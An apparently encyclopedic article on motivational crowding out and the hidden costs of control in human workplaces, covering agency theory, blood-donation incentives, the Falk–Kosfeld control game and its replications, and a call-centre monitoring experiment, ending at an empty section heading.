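# Hidden Costs of Control and Motivational Crowding Out in Human Organizations

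## Control and motivation: the basic ideas

Control is any step by which one party monitors another, restricts the other's choices or attaches sanctions to them. For example, employers check attendance and record calls, tax offices audit returns, and managers decide which purchases need a second signature. Control is usually meant to get more or better work, but psychologists and economists have described cases in which people contribute less when they are controlled than when they are left free. They still disagree about how common such cases are. They call the underlying process motivational crowding out, which is a fall in someone's willingness to contribute voluntarily, caused by control or incentives. The hidden cost of control is the contribution that the controlling party loses in this way.

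### The principal–agent problem

A homeowner hires a painter by the day and leaves for work. The painter should sand the old surface before painting, but sanding is slow and dusty, and that evening a sanded wall looks much like an unsanded one. A few years later, the unsanded wall starts to peel. Economists call the homeowner, who wants the work done, the principal, and the painter, who does it, the agent. Their interests differ because the painter has to do the sanding while the owner gets the benefit. Only the painter knows how much sanding was done. Shareholders and managers have the same relationship, as do citizens and officials.

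Standard agency theory assumes that an agent likes pay and dislikes effort, and so shirks whenever shirking is safe. Monitoring makes shirking riskier. *Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?* (Dickinson and Villeval, 2004) tests the theory with a laboratory job. The agent earns 100 points if nobody checks the output or if a check finds at least 75 units. The wage falls to 60 if a check finds between 40 and 75 units, and to 20 if it finds fewer than 40. Producing 40 units costs the agent nothing, while reaching 75 costs 20 points on average. An agent who stops at 40 therefore saves 20 points but risks losing 40. If the probability of a check is m, the expected loss is 40m, so a self-interested agent produces 75 units only when the principal checks at least half the time. If checks are less frequent, the agent produces 40 units, and if there are no checks, the agent produces nothing.

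Under these assumptions, more control can never reduce effort. A principal might still monitor lightly, but only because inspectors and cameras cost money. The calculation leaves out agents who would have sanded the wall without being controlled, and agents who care how the principal behaves.

### Two effects with opposite signs

In *Does Monitoring Increase Work Effort?* (1993), the economist Bruno Frey argued that principals and agents often have what he called a psychological contract, a set of unwritten expectations about how each will treat the other. Where one exists, agents take increased monitoring as a sign of distrust and reduce their effort. Frey named this the crowding-out effect and contrasted it with the disciplining effect, the principal's gain from making shirking impossible or costly through control. In a companion article of the same year, whose abstract appears in Chrononaut's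 *Noted without comment* (2009), he argued that a principal who underestimates agents' morale violates an implicit contract, and that the agents respond by withdrawing their "excess morale", the part of their effort that nobody was enforcing.

Frey and Jegen (2000), in *Motivation Crowding Theory*, wrote the argument as an equation. Let P be the agent's performance and E the extent of the principal's intervention. The agent raises P until the benefit of a little more performance equals its cost. A change in E can shift both sides of that balance, and P then adjusts until they are equal again. In simplified notation the result is a sum of two terms:

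dP/dE = (−c / s) + (b / s)

The first term is the disciplining effect, where c is the change that one more unit of control makes to the cost of performing, relative to shirking. Control that puts shirkers at risk lowers this relative cost, so c is negative and the term as a whole is positive. The second term is the crowding effect, where b is the change in the benefit the agent gets from performing. If the camera spoils the painter's pride in the job or his goodwill towards the owner, b is negative. The divisor s, which is always positive, measures how quickly further performance becomes more costly and less rewarding, and so determines how far the agent adjusts.

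In standard agency theory, b is zero and control always raises performance. If c is zero, meaning that control has no disciplining force, and b is negative, control always lowers performance. In general, both effects are present and the net effect can have either sign. When agents see an intervention as support, b can also be positive, which Frey and Jegen call crowding in.

The equation by itself can fit any result, because nobody observes b directly and some value of b will always match the data. Testable predictions come from claims about when b is large. In 1993, Frey claimed that crowding out tends to dominate in personal relationships, while discipline tends to dominate in abstract ones, such as those in a competitive market.

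The evidence for that claim is suggestive at best. Frey and Jegen rely on Harry Barkema's study of 116 managers in medium-sized Dutch firms in 1985. Managers who were regulated more closely worked longer hours if a parent company supervised them, and shorter hours if their firm's own chief executive did. Barkema found no significant effect for managers supervised by a board of directors, an intermediate case. Frey had predicted this pattern. But Barkema measured effort by hours worked and control by how regular, formal and specific the managers' evaluations were. Dickinson and Villeval object that such evaluations have no direct connection with hours.

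Their own experiment varied the relationship between principal and agent. Some pairs stayed anonymous and changed every round. Others stayed together, introduced themselves beforehand and knew that they could discuss each other's decisions at the end. The principal chose the probability of a check, paying more for frequent checks, and the agent performed a real task on a computer. Most agents worked harder under closer monitoring, in personal pairs as well as anonymous ones. A significant share also reached the full 75 units for principals who showed no wish to monitor, which a purely self-interested agent would never do. Crowding out appeared only when the pair had a personal link, the principal profited from the agent's output, and monitoring exceeded the level that self-interest on both sides would have produced. These results support Frey's claim that crowding out exists, but in this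 setting the positive effect of monitoring on effort was usually larger.

The amount of control also matters. Frey and Jegen point out that an agent can lose only as much intrinsic motivation (the willingness to do something for its own sake, without pay or pressure) as he has. Once it is gone, further incentives raise effort in the ordinary way. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found this pattern with payments in 1998. Larger payments produced better performance than smaller ones, but only the well-paid groups did as well as those who were unpaid. If control works the same way, comparing strict with very strict supervision will show only the disciplining effect of control. Researchers therefore need a group under little or no control to detect crowding out.

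### From blood donors to employees

The idea is older than Frey's article and began with payment. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), Richard Titmuss, a British professor of social administration, compared blood supply in Britain and the United States. British donors were unpaid. In the United States, about half the blood collected between 1965 and 1967 was bought outright, and true volunteers gave only 7 percent, according to figures from the book cited in a New York Review of Books review. About 30 percent of American blood was wasted, against 2 percent in Britain, and American patients caught hepatitis from transfusions several times as often as British patients. Titmuss concluded that commerce in blood "represses the expression of altruism".

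Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, two leading economists of the time, reviewed Titmuss's book and saw no reason why a higher price would not bring in more blood. Titmuss had more success with policy. Healy recounts in *Last Best Gifts* that Titmuss's book helped move the American system towards voluntary donation.

Niza, Tung and Marteau (2013), in *Incentivizing Blood Donation*, say that Titmuss's argument about payment concerned the quality of the blood, the cost of the system and the moral worth of giving, and that he did not predict a smaller supply, though later writers often credit him with that prediction. They searched for experiments on quantity and found seven that met their criteria, with 93,328 participants, of which they could pool five. The odds of donating were 1.22 times as high with an incentive as without, but the confidence interval ran from 0.91 to 1.63, so the true effect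 could be a sizeable gain or a slight loss.

Other evidence suggests more strongly that rewards increase blood donation. In *Rewarding Altruism*, a field experiment with nearly 100,000 people, those who could earn a reward donated more, and the increase was larger when the reward was worth more. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed observational and experimental field studies in *Science* and reported that 18 of 19 incentives had increased donations (quoted in Freakonomics' *Is Paying for Blood a Good Idea After All?*). Macis attributes the earlier pessimism to uncontrolled studies, surveys and hypothetical questions. Blood donation, the best-known example of crowding out, is therefore one of the weaker ones, at least when the outcome is the amount of blood collected.

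A separate line of work began in psychology. In 1971 Edward Deci published the first of his puzzle experiments, which tested whether pay weakens people's interest in a task they already enjoy. Psychologists in this tradition usually look at what people do after the reward ends, whereas economists look at how much people supply while it is on offer. The two approaches can give different results. In *Rewarding Altruism*, donations fell briefly after the offer ended, partly because people had donated earlier to get the reward. Someone who looked only at those weeks might wrongly conclude that people had become less willing to donate.

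Frey combined the two lines of work. Psychologists had written about the hidden cost of rewards, and he extended the claim to every external intervention, including commands and regulations backed by penalties. This allowed a theory about paying volunteers to be applied to supervising employees.

### Monitoring, restriction, sanctions and rewards

The extension needs separate evidence because the interventions it groups together affect the agent in different ways. A homeowner who installs a camera is monitoring her painter, who can still do everything he could before, but she now learns what he does. If she locks away the cheap paint, she restricts his choices without having to watch him. Deducting pay for every unsanded wall is a sanction, and paying a bonus for every sanded one is a reward. Rewards are not control in the strict sense, although much of the evidence for crowding out concerns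 them.

Even among rewards, findings from one setting do not carry over to another. In a 1993 Swiss survey that Frey and Jegen describe, 50.8 percent of respondents would accept a nuclear waste repository in their community. When the interviewers added that parliament would pay each resident between 2,500 and 7,500 francs a year, acceptance fell to 24.6 percent, and the size of the sum made no significant difference. The offer was hypothetical, however, and researchers had drawn wrong conclusions about blood donation from the same kind of evidence. By contrast, in 19 studies of payments for quitting smoking covered by *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, more people quit while the money was available, and afterwards they did no worse than people who had never been offered it.

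None of this shows what happens when a supervisor watches someone or takes away an option. Real systems also combine these tools. Dickinson and Villeval's experiment paired monitoring with a sanction, so an agent who resented the checks may have resented either being watched or the threatened pay cut. The control game, a laboratory game, comes closer to isolating restriction because the principal's only power is to rule out the lowest contributions.

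### Why control might backfire

Researchers have offered several explanations for a fall in effort under control, and more than one may apply to the same case:

- Resentment: the agent takes control as a hostile act and answers it by giving less.
- Loss of autonomy: the agent no longer experiences the work as a free choice and loses interest in it.
- Inference from the principal's choice: the agent concludes from the decision to control that the principal distrusts him, or knows something discouraging about the task or the other workers.
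- A duty turned into a price: a fine makes a broken obligation look like a service that one may buy.
- Effort moved to what is measured: the agent works harder on whatever the principal counts and neglects the rest.

These explanations assume different things about the agent. Resentment depends on how the agent judges the principal's motives. IZA World of Labor's *Fairness and motivation* explains that people judge whether an action is kind or hostile by its intention as well as its consequences. The same camera could therefore provoke one painter and leave another indifferent, if the second knows that the insurer required it. But an agent can shift effort to what is measured without having any feelings about the principal. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016*, illustrates this with Bengt Holmström's model of an agent with several tasks, in which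 a manager whose bonus depends on short-term cash flow may neglect the company's long-term health. A wholly selfish agent would do this too, so standard agency theory can explain this cost of control without any crowding out.

### Morale and performance

Many studies of control measure how people feel about it, and people often dislike it. This is evidence about the second term of the equation but doesn't settle the first. Siegel's dissertation on electronic monitoring at work summarizes earlier psychological research as finding mostly negative effects on employees' well-being and attitudes, but positive effects on their performance.

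Control can reduce workers' motivation and still raise average output. Suppose that half the workers are opportunists, who contribute only what the employer enforces, and the other half willingly produce 75 units each. Without control, the average is 37.5. If the employer enforces a minimum of 40, the opportunists rise from 0 to 40, while the willing workers, offended, drop from 75 to 50. Every willing worker is less motivated, as a survey would show, yet the average rises to 45. If eight workers in ten were willing and each type reacted as before, the same rule would cut the average from 60 to 48.

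Output figures can also make control look better than it is. If the employer counts walls painted and the workers have stopped sanding, recorded performance rises while quality falls. Low morale may also lead people to resign or stop helping colleagues, which the figures may not capture. To show that control has backfired, a researcher has to compare what people contribute with and without it, including the work that nobody was checking.

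## The Falk–Kosfeld control game and its repetitions

The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld introduced the control game in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006) and found that control backfired. The game has since become a common laboratory test of whether control backfires. Researchers who repeated it usually also found that many agents gave less when controlled, but control seldom left the principal worse off overall.

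### The game

Two strangers, an agent and a principal, play the game once, anonymously. The agent starts with 120 points and the principal with none. The agent chooses how many points, x, to give up, and the principal receives twice that number, so they end with 120 − x and 2x. Giving points represents effort at work, which benefits the employer more than it burdens the worker.

Before the agent chooses, the principal decides whether to control him. An uncontrolled agent can give any whole number of points from 0 to 120. A controlled agent must give at least a minimum, which Falk and Kosfeld set at 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the treatment. The principal pays nothing to impose the minimum.

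A selfish agent gives 0 when free and exactly the minimum when controlled. If all agents were selfish, every principal should control, since a minimum of 10 would earn her 20 points instead of nothing. Agents who care about equity give more. The two players end up equal when 120 − x = 2x, so an agent who wants equal payoffs gives 40, which leaves each player with 80 points. He gives 40 with or without a minimum of 10, because the minimum only removes choices he was not going to make. A less generous agent might give 25 in both cases. So if agents care only about the final points, control either raises x or leaves it unchanged, and an agent who gives 25 when free and 15 when controlled is reacting to something other than the final points.

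Falk and Kosfeld collected the agents' choices by the strategy method. Before learning the principal's decision, each agent states the x he will give if she leaves him free and the x he will give if she controls him. The computer then carries out the choice that matches her decision. Either choice may cost the agent real money, so he has a reason to answer both truthfully. The researchers can compare the two choices for every agent, and they need not worry that controlled and free agents were different sorts of people.

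The drawback is that the agent responds to a decision he has only imagined, with the alternative beside it on the screen. That could exaggerate the contrast between the two cases or weaken any resentment. But the reaction does not depend on the method. Kessler and Leider (2014), in *Procedural Fairness and the Cost of Control*, told agents the principal's actual decision before they chose, and in the treatment closest to Falk and Kosfeld's game, many of them still gave less under control.

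### What agents and principals did

Average contributions were lower under control at all three minimums. Burdin, Halliday and Landini (2018), in *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control*, later used the original data to calculate confidence intervals for these differences.

| Minimum | Average x when free | Average x when controlled | Fall | 95% interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
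| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 12.9 | 8.5 to 17.4 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 5.5 | 2.8 to 8.2 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 | 1.3 | −3.1 to 5.7 |

A minimum of 5 halved the average contribution, so the principal's expected income dropped from about 50 points to about 24. With a minimum of 20, the drop was small enough to be due to chance. A higher minimum takes more from agents who would otherwise give little, which can offset what willing agents hold back. A low minimum gets almost nothing from unwilling agents and can still discourage willing ones from giving more.

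With a minimum of 10, most agents (57 percent) gave less under control, but 25 percent gave more and 18 percent gave the same.

Most principals left their agents free. In the treatment with a minimum of 10, only 29 percent imposed it. Principals who controlled said they expected less from a free agent than those who did not. Such a belief is hard to correct, because a principal who expects little imposes the minimum, receives little, and never finds out what her agent would have given freely.

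Falk and Kosfeld also ran a version in which the principal set a wage and decided whether to impose the minimum. Agents gave more in return for higher wages, as they usually do in such experiments, but control still reduced what many of them gave, even when pay was generous.

### Distrust or lost freedom

When a principal imposes a minimum, she removes some of the agent's options and also shows him that she chose to remove them. To find out which of these lowered contributions, Falk and Kosfeld ran a treatment in which the rules of the experiment, rather than the principal, set the minimum at 10. Agents chose a number from 10 to 120. They had the same options and payoffs as agents whose principals had imposed a minimum of 10, yet they gave 28.7 points on average instead of 17.5. Since only the principal's decision differed, Falk and Kosfeld concluded that agents were reacting to her distrust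 rather than to having fewer options.

Falk and Kosfeld also asked agents how they perceived control. Those who had reduced their contributions most often mentioned distrust and a lack of autonomy. Distrust fits the results better than lack of autonomy does, because agents under the fixed minimum had no more autonomy than those whose principals chose to control them, yet they gave the most.

Burdin and colleagues saw a gap in this argument. An agent who was only ever offered the numbers from 10 to 120 has not lost anything, but one who could have had the full range might resent losing part of it, whoever caused the loss. To test this, they added a third player, who received a flat five dollars and decided whether to impose the minimum of 10. The principal still collected 2x but had no say in the decision. Agents should have given less under this player's control too if they disliked losing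 options, but not if they only disliked being distrusted by the principal.

Only 2 of the 53 agents in this treatment gave less when controlled, compared with 16 of 38 in a parallel treatment in which the principal decided. This is stronger evidence against the autonomy explanation than the fixed minimum, at least for a short game with strangers. Burdin and colleagues also gave agents a questionnaire on how much they seek choice and self-determination. High scorers were no more likely than others to give less under control.

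When the principal decided whether to control the agent, free agents gave an average of 21.2 points and controlled agents 17.5. When the third player decided, free agents gave 12.9 and controlled agents 18.0. Controlled agents gave almost the same amount in both treatments, but free agents gave about eight points more when the principal had left them free than when the third player had. Burdin and colleagues concluded that agents reward principals for trust but do not punish them for distrust.

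To tell a punishment from a missing reward, we need to know what agents give a principal who has shown neither trust nor distrust. The two experiments gave different answers. Under Falk and Kosfeld's fixed minimum the figure was 28.7, which makes the 17.5 of controlled agents look like a punishment. Under third-player control it was 18.0, which makes the same 17.5 look normal. The question remains open, partly because Burdin and colleagues used small samples and the difference between their two groups of free agents was only just significant (p = 0.044). Their agents also named a contribution for the free case next to one for the controlled case, whereas agents under the fixed minimum had nothing to compare it with.

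A principal's income is the same whether she has lost a reward or suffered a punishment, but the difference may affect who should hold the power to control. Burdin and colleagues point out that if agents reward restraint, a principal does better to keep that power and not use it than to give it to a neutral outsider, such as a consultancy, whose restraint brings her no goodwill. Economists have also modelled the decision to control as a signal of what the principal knows or believes, and others have applied this idea to fines.

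### Splitting the effect on the principal

The change that control makes to the principal's payoff is the sum of two parts:

direct part = 2·max(minimum − x free, 0)

indirect part = 2·(x controlled − max(minimum, x free))

The direct part, the disciplining effect, is the number of points the principal gains by forcing a low contributor up to the minimum. The indirect part is the remainder, the difference between what the agent gives under control and what he would have given if he had changed his contribution only as far as the minimum required. When the indirect part is negative, it is the hidden cost. The factor 2 appears because the principal receives two points for each point the agent gives up.

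Suppose an agent gives 30 points when free and 16 under a minimum of 10. The direct part is zero because he would have given more than 10 anyway. The indirect part is 2·(16 − 30) = −28, so the principal loses 28 points by imposing the minimum.

No single agent can produce both a direct gain and a hidden cost. An agent who would have given 4 points produces a direct gain of 12, and he cannot give less than the minimum. Hidden costs come only from agents who would have given more than the minimum without being controlled.

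The split also separates two claims, that control has hidden costs and that control backfires. Control has hidden costs if the indirect part is negative on average, and it backfires if that part is negative enough to outweigh the direct part. Researchers test for hidden costs by raising every free choice below the minimum up to the minimum, then comparing the adjusted choices with the controlled ones. To test whether control backfires, they make the same comparison without the adjustment. Most of the disagreement over Falk and Kosfeld's result is about whether control backfires.

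### Running the game again

Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the game four times with 476 students and published the results in *Hidden costs of control: four repetitions and an extension* (2012). Each repetition included the minimums of 5 and 10, for a total of eight treatments. Hidden costs appeared in three of the four repetitions but significantly outweighed the benefits of control in only one of the eight treatments.

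Their subjects were also less trusting than Falk and Kosfeld's. Burdin and colleagues report that between 57 and 83 percent of principals imposed the minimum of 10, compared with 29 percent in 2006. Between 41 and 45 percent of agents gave less when controlled, compared with 57 percent in 2006.

Other repetitions had similar results. Burdin and colleagues' two-player treatment repeated the game and found clear hidden costs but no significant loss for the principal. Kessler and Leider list several more experiments, including one by Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic on whether agents regard control as legitimate. In that experiment, some agents gave less under control, but the average did not fall significantly.

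Several of these experiments were small, however, so their insignificant results do not show that control had no effect. Kessler and Leider point to an experiment by Hagemann in which control lowered the average contribution by 5.3 points, nearly the same as the 5.5 that Falk and Kosfeld found at the same minimum. Only Falk and Kosfeld's result was significant, because they had 72 agents in that treatment and Hagemann had 30. In Burdin and colleagues' sample of 38 agents, the fall was 3.8 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 8.2, which is compatible with both no loss and the full loss that Falk and Kosfeld reported in 2006. Ziegelmeyer's eight treatments averaged about 30 agents, so each one alone had a fair chance of missing a loss of this size.

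Small samples probably do not explain all the variation in results. Kessler and Leider note that in the experiments of Ploner's group, control lowered contributions in some pools of students and raised them in others. If the true effect were a uniform loss of five or six points, the estimates should scatter around that figure, and few should show control raising contributions. It seems more likely that the loss varies with the people who play, and that it was relatively large among Falk and Kosfeld's subjects.

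FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, a page in an online atlas of replication attempts, lists only the work of Ziegelmeyer and his coauthors and records the outcome as "mixed". The atlas omits the repetition by Burdin and colleagues, but the description is fair. Many agents in this game do give less when a principal controls them, but it is much less certain that the principal earns less as a result.

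Economists have long wondered why real contracts leave so much unspecified, and Falk and Kosfeld suggested that employers may do so to show trust. According to Kessler and Leider, researchers who failed to find a loss for the principal argued that hidden costs are unlikely to be the reason. If the gains from control usually offset the losses from willing agents' reactions, an employer has little to gain from leaving it out.

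### When the stakes are hypothetical

Ziegelmeyer and his coauthors also gave 228 subjects the game with hypothetical stakes. The hidden costs of control outweighed its benefits in this version, but not in most of the treatments with real money, so the hypothetical answers alone would have been misleading.

One plausible reason is that an agent who only says he would give 40 points to a trusting principal loses nothing by saying so, and a higher answer for the free case leaves more room for a drop in the controlled one. People may also find it easier to say they would resent control than to act on that resentment. When employees say in a questionnaire that monitoring would make them work less, their answer is decent evidence that they dislike monitoring but poor evidence of how much less they would do.

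### Close and distant relationships

Dickinson and Villeval's experiment gave some support to Frey's claim that crowding out is stronger in personal relationships. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2015), in *Social Distance and Control Aversion*, object that the agents who stayed with one principal could also build a reputation with her, so personal contact may not have caused the stronger crowding out.

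The experiment kept the rules the same and changed only where people played. In Jena and Konstanz, 208 students played in a laboratory, where they had seen one another come in, and 232 played over the internet from wherever they liked. Agents chose an effort from 1 to 10, and the principal could impose a minimum of 2 or 3. Raising effort from 1 to 3 cost the agent 3 points and earned the principal 28.

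| Setting | No control | Minimum of 2 | Minimum of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, average effort | 3.46 | 3.51 | 3.63 |
| Internet, average effort | 2.79 | 3.15 | 3.60 |

Control did not lower average effort in either setting. By itself, the minimum of 2 raised average effort by about half a unit in both, because agents who would have done the least had to do more. Agents' reaction to control then lowered it by 0.44 units in the laboratory, nearly the whole gain, but by only 0.17 on the internet. Laboratory agents also did more when they were not controlled, so they had more goodwill to lose. Both findings agree with Frey.

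The comparison has its own weakness. Besides being farther from the other participants than people in a laboratory are, people at home can do something else during the experiment, and no experimenter is in the room. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer count both of these differences as social distance, so we cannot tell from their data which one mattered.

The principals did not foresee any of this. In both settings they chose the highest minimum, 3, about 70 percent of the time, and they expected control to raise effort by similar amounts. That choice earned them the most money on average in both settings, but they did not realize how little they gained from it in the laboratory.

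Gerhard Riener and Simon Wiederhold studied another kind of closeness in *Team Building and Hidden Costs of Control* (2016). Some subjects first played a coordination game together, which gave them a shared experience, while others worked on a task alone. Agents with the shared experience gave more than the others, and control reduced their effort more. An employer who spends money on team building may therefore lose more by controlling the team afterwards.

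### Control by agreement

Kessler and Leider suspected that agents care how control comes about. At the University of Pennsylvania, 464 students each played 20 rounds, with a new random partner every time. The payoffs were the same as Falk and Kosfeld's, but the minimum was only 4 points. Before each round, the two players could make a non-binding agreement that whoever became the agent would give 40. Kessler and Leider added this step to raise contributions, because a hidden cost is easier to see when agents start from a high level.

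In the baseline treatment, the principal alone decided whether to impose a minimum on the agent. In the mutual treatment, one player decided before either knew their role, and the minimum then applied to whoever became the agent. In the consent treatment, the minimum applied only if both players asked for it, again before they knew their roles. The figures below are for pairs who had agreed on 40 points.

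| Who decides on the minimum | Average x if the other player does not want it | Average x if the other player wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal alone (baseline) | 29.3 | 23.6 |
| One player, before roles are known (mutual) | 27.3 | 25.0 |
| Both players, before roles are known (consent) | 19.8 | 22.2 |

In the baseline, a player who wanted the minimum received almost six points less than one who did not. The difference was smaller and no longer significant in the mutual treatment, and under consent, players who wanted the minimum received slightly more. When one player decided early but could bind only the other, agents behaved almost exactly as in the baseline, so the timing of the decision does not explain these results. Kessler and Leider conclude that control backfires only when one side imposes it on the other.

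On a less flattering reading of the table, a fair procedure removes the penalty for controlling mainly by removing the reward for trusting. Agents gave between 22 and 25 points to a partner who wanted the minimum, however the decision was made, but what they gave a partner who did not want it fell by about a third between the baseline and the consent treatment. This resembles what Burdin and colleagues found with their third player. Perhaps declining a minimum is a clear sign of trust only if the minimum would bind somebody else. A player who might become the agent himself may decline it to keep the option of giving nothing. These figures offer little evidence that consultation would get more work out of controlled staff.

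For pairs without an agreement to give 40, contributions were higher in all three treatments when the other player wanted the minimum, although not always significantly so. These pairs had less goodwill to lose, and a minimum of 4 raised some agents' contributions from zero. Kessler and Leider infer that a principal loses by controlling only if she imposes the minimum on her own and only on the agent, it is too low to get much from unwilling agents, and agents would have given a good deal without it.

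### Experience and repeated play

Falk and Kosfeld's subjects played once, so some may have misread the situation or acted on an impulse they would later have regretted. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer's subjects played ten rounds and learned the result of each. Their aversion to control was slightly stronger in the last five rounds than in the first five, both in the laboratory and on the internet, so confusion is an unlikely explanation for it.

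Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer matched these subjects so that no one met the same partner twice and no one's behaviour could affect him later, even indirectly through other players. But an employee who works for the same manager for years may hold back effort to teach her not to control him, or keep it up because he wants a promotion, and she has time to learn what he does when she doesn't control him. Ten rounds with ten strangers can show that the reaction persists with practice, but not how it develops between two people who expect to go on working together.

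## A call centre and an online labour market: who responds to control

Falk and Kosfeld's agents in Zurich gave about 5.5 points less on average when a principal imposed a minimum of 10. In Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner's first repetition of the experiment, in Jena, controlled agents gave about 0.8 points more. The game was the same, but the proportions of students who gave more under control and who gave less were very different in the two groups.

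### The break-even mix

| Place | Gave more when controlled | Average increase | Gave less when controlled | Average decrease | Net change per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich | 25% | 9.2 | 57% | 13.6 | −5.5 |
| Jena | 59% | 9.2 | 28% | 16.5 | +0.8 |

The remaining agents gave the same amount either way. To get the net change, multiply each group's share by its average change and subtract the losses from the gains:

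Zurich: 0.25 × 9.2 − 0.57 × 13.6 ≈ −5.5

Jena: 0.59 × 9.2 − 0.28 × 16.5 ≈ +0.8

The average increase of 9.2 is close to the minimum of 10. This suggests that most of the agents who gave more were opportunists, who would have given little or nothing if left free. The agents who gave less behaved like reciprocators, people who answer good treatment with effort and bad treatment with less effort. Control makes no difference to the principal when the gains from one group equal the losses from the other, which happens when

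share who give more / share who give less = average decrease / average increase

In Zurich the right-hand side is 13.6 / 9.2, or about 1.5, so principals would have gained from control only if there had been more than three opportunists for every two reciprocators. There was less than one opportunist for every two reciprocators. In Jena the break-even ratio was higher, about 1.8, because the reciprocators there cut their contributions more sharply, but there were 2.1 opportunists for each reciprocator. With Jena's reactions and Zurich's proportions, principals would have lost 7.1 points per agent by using control. The Jena principals gained from control because they had more opportunists per reciprocator.

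A gain of 0.8 is too small to distinguish from zero in samples of this size, but the difference between 25 and 59 percent is large. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) note that the share of control-averse people, who contribute less when controlled than when free, has differed between laboratories in different countries.

A higher minimum, m, changes the break-even ratio in two ways. Suppose that opportunists give nothing when free and exactly m when controlled, while reciprocators give 30 when free. The principal then gains m from each opportunist by imposing control, and loses at most 30 − m from each reciprocator, who cannot give less than m either. If every reciprocator gives only m, the principal breaks even with (30 − m) / m opportunists per reciprocator.

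| Minimum | Gain from each opportunist | Largest loss from each reciprocator | Opportunists needed per reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 |

In this worst case, control with a minimum of 5 raises the principal's earnings only if more than five in six agents are opportunists, but that threshold falls to one in three with a minimum of 20. This fits Falk and Kosfeld's finding that control cost the principal less at higher minimums.

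In most jobs, a principal cannot simply set a high minimum, because she can enforce only what she can observe. She also has to choose her controls without knowing how many opportunists she employs, because people who shirk usually hide it.

### Pledges nobody had made

In 1994 an American company that solicited donations by telephone tested how many of its callers would cheat if it stopped checking. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) analysed the results in *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*.

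The callers worked at 16 sites and asked people to pledge money to non-profit organizations. They earned a basic salary and a bonus for exceeding a target number of pledges. The company paid the bonus before the money arrived, so a caller could increase his pay by reporting pledges that nobody had made. To discourage this, head office called back some of the supposed donors. Each week it told callers and their supervisors which pledges were bad and deducted them from the callers' bonuses. It rarely did more than that, because some donors do change their minds, but a caller with an unusually large number of bad pledges could eventually lose his job.

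Every check cost as much as the original call, so the chief executive wanted to make as few as possible. Over the previous year the company had lowered the checking rate at all sites from 25 percent of pledges to 10 percent. It now lowered the rate to 5 percent at 12 sites. At the other four it secretly raised the rate to 25 percent but reported only some of the results, so that the rate appeared to callers to be 0, 2, 5 or 10 percent. The company assigned these four apparent rates at random and changed three of them after eight weeks. Neither the callers nor their supervisors knew about the experiment. The company could therefore see what callers did when they believed that few pledges were being checked.

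Nagin and colleagues counted a pledge as suspicious if the donor's number was disconnected, or if the person who answered denied having pledged or had only asked for information. They did not count pledges from donors who later changed their minds. When the visible checking rate was zero, there were about 3 more suspicious pledges per 100 verified ones than when the company checked a quarter of all pledges, a large increase given the average of about 2 per 100. At rates between 2 and 10 percent, the increases were mostly much smaller and did not change steadily with the rate.

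The researchers also followed 156 employees who had filled in a questionnaire just before the experiment. At the site with a visible rate of zero, 39 of them reported 81 suspicious pledges in the first full week and 124 in the next, after seeing that none of the first week's had come back to them. Sixteen of the 39 reported more in the second week. Some of that is chance, since 9 of 27 employees also reported more at the site where the visible rate stayed at 10 percent. But suspicious pledges rose by 1.1 per employee at the zero-rate site, compared with 0.4 at the 10 percent site. Cancellations by donors who had changed their minds fell at the zero-rate site during the same week, so bad luck does not explain the rise.

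Most of the suspicious pledges came from callers who had already got away with one. These callers might have been habitual cheats who would have carried on at any checking rate. To account for this, Nagin and colleagues compared each caller's behaviour across weeks and used only the differences in unreported pledges caused by the company's changes to the checking rate. They estimated that getting away with one suspicious pledge led to about 0.7 more the following week.

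Many employees did not respond at all. In a typical week of the experiment, the median caller in the sample had almost no suspicious pledges, while the caller at the 95th percentile had between 2.6 and 9.7, depending on the week. Employees probably earned more by reporting false pledges. An employee with one suspicious pledge in the week before the experiment earned about $41 a month more than a similar employee with none, or roughly 5 percent of average pay.

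### What callers thought of their employer

The questionnaire asked employees whether the company cared about their well-being, whether it took advantage of them and whether it was a good place to work. Nagin and colleagues combined the answers into one score and split the employees at the median. Each suspicious pledge that went unreported was followed by 0.89 more suspicious pledges the next week among employees with the better opinion of the company, and by 1.60 more among those with the worse opinion.

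This difference has at least two possible explanations. Employees who like their job have more to lose by being dismissed, which would make them cautious even if they were entirely selfish. Or they may feel worse about cheating a company that treats them well. Fear of losing a good job should also have made employees more cautious if they expected trouble finding an equivalent one, but these employees were less cautious, with 1.31 further suspicious pledges for each unreported one, against 0.73 among employees who thought they could easily find similar work. Nagin and colleagues therefore lean towards the second explanation, though they call their evidence indirect. They also suggest that people with poor impulse control may know they would struggle to find another job, and may be quicker to take an easy gain.

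The company did not randomly choose which employees to treat better, so the link between treatment and honesty is a correlation. Someone who feels little obligation to others may both cheat more and think worse of his employer, in which case kinder managers would not reduce cheating much. The researchers mention that a trait such as empathy could explain both.

The experiment is strong evidence of opportunism. A sizeable minority of these employees cheated more when cheating became safe, which shows that the checks had been restraining them. It is much weaker evidence about crowding out. The company lowered the checking rate in secret, so no caller could take the change as a sign of trust and work harder in return. Employees had also known since they were hired that pledges might be checked, and they still knew it during the experiment, so any offence this caused would have been present throughout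 their employment.

The measure of cheating is also poorly suited to finding hidden costs. An honest caller reports no false pledges with or without checks. If he resents the checks, he may make fewer calls or sound less convincing, but neither would show up as a suspicious pledge. The company's employees also stayed only briefly and had little connection with the charities they were calling for, and Nagin and colleagues point out that such workers are unlikely to have strong intrinsic motivation. For the break-even calculation, the call centre study shows that the gains from controlling opportunists can be large in a real job, but it leaves the losses from reciprocators almost unmeasured.

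### A limit that was easy to evade

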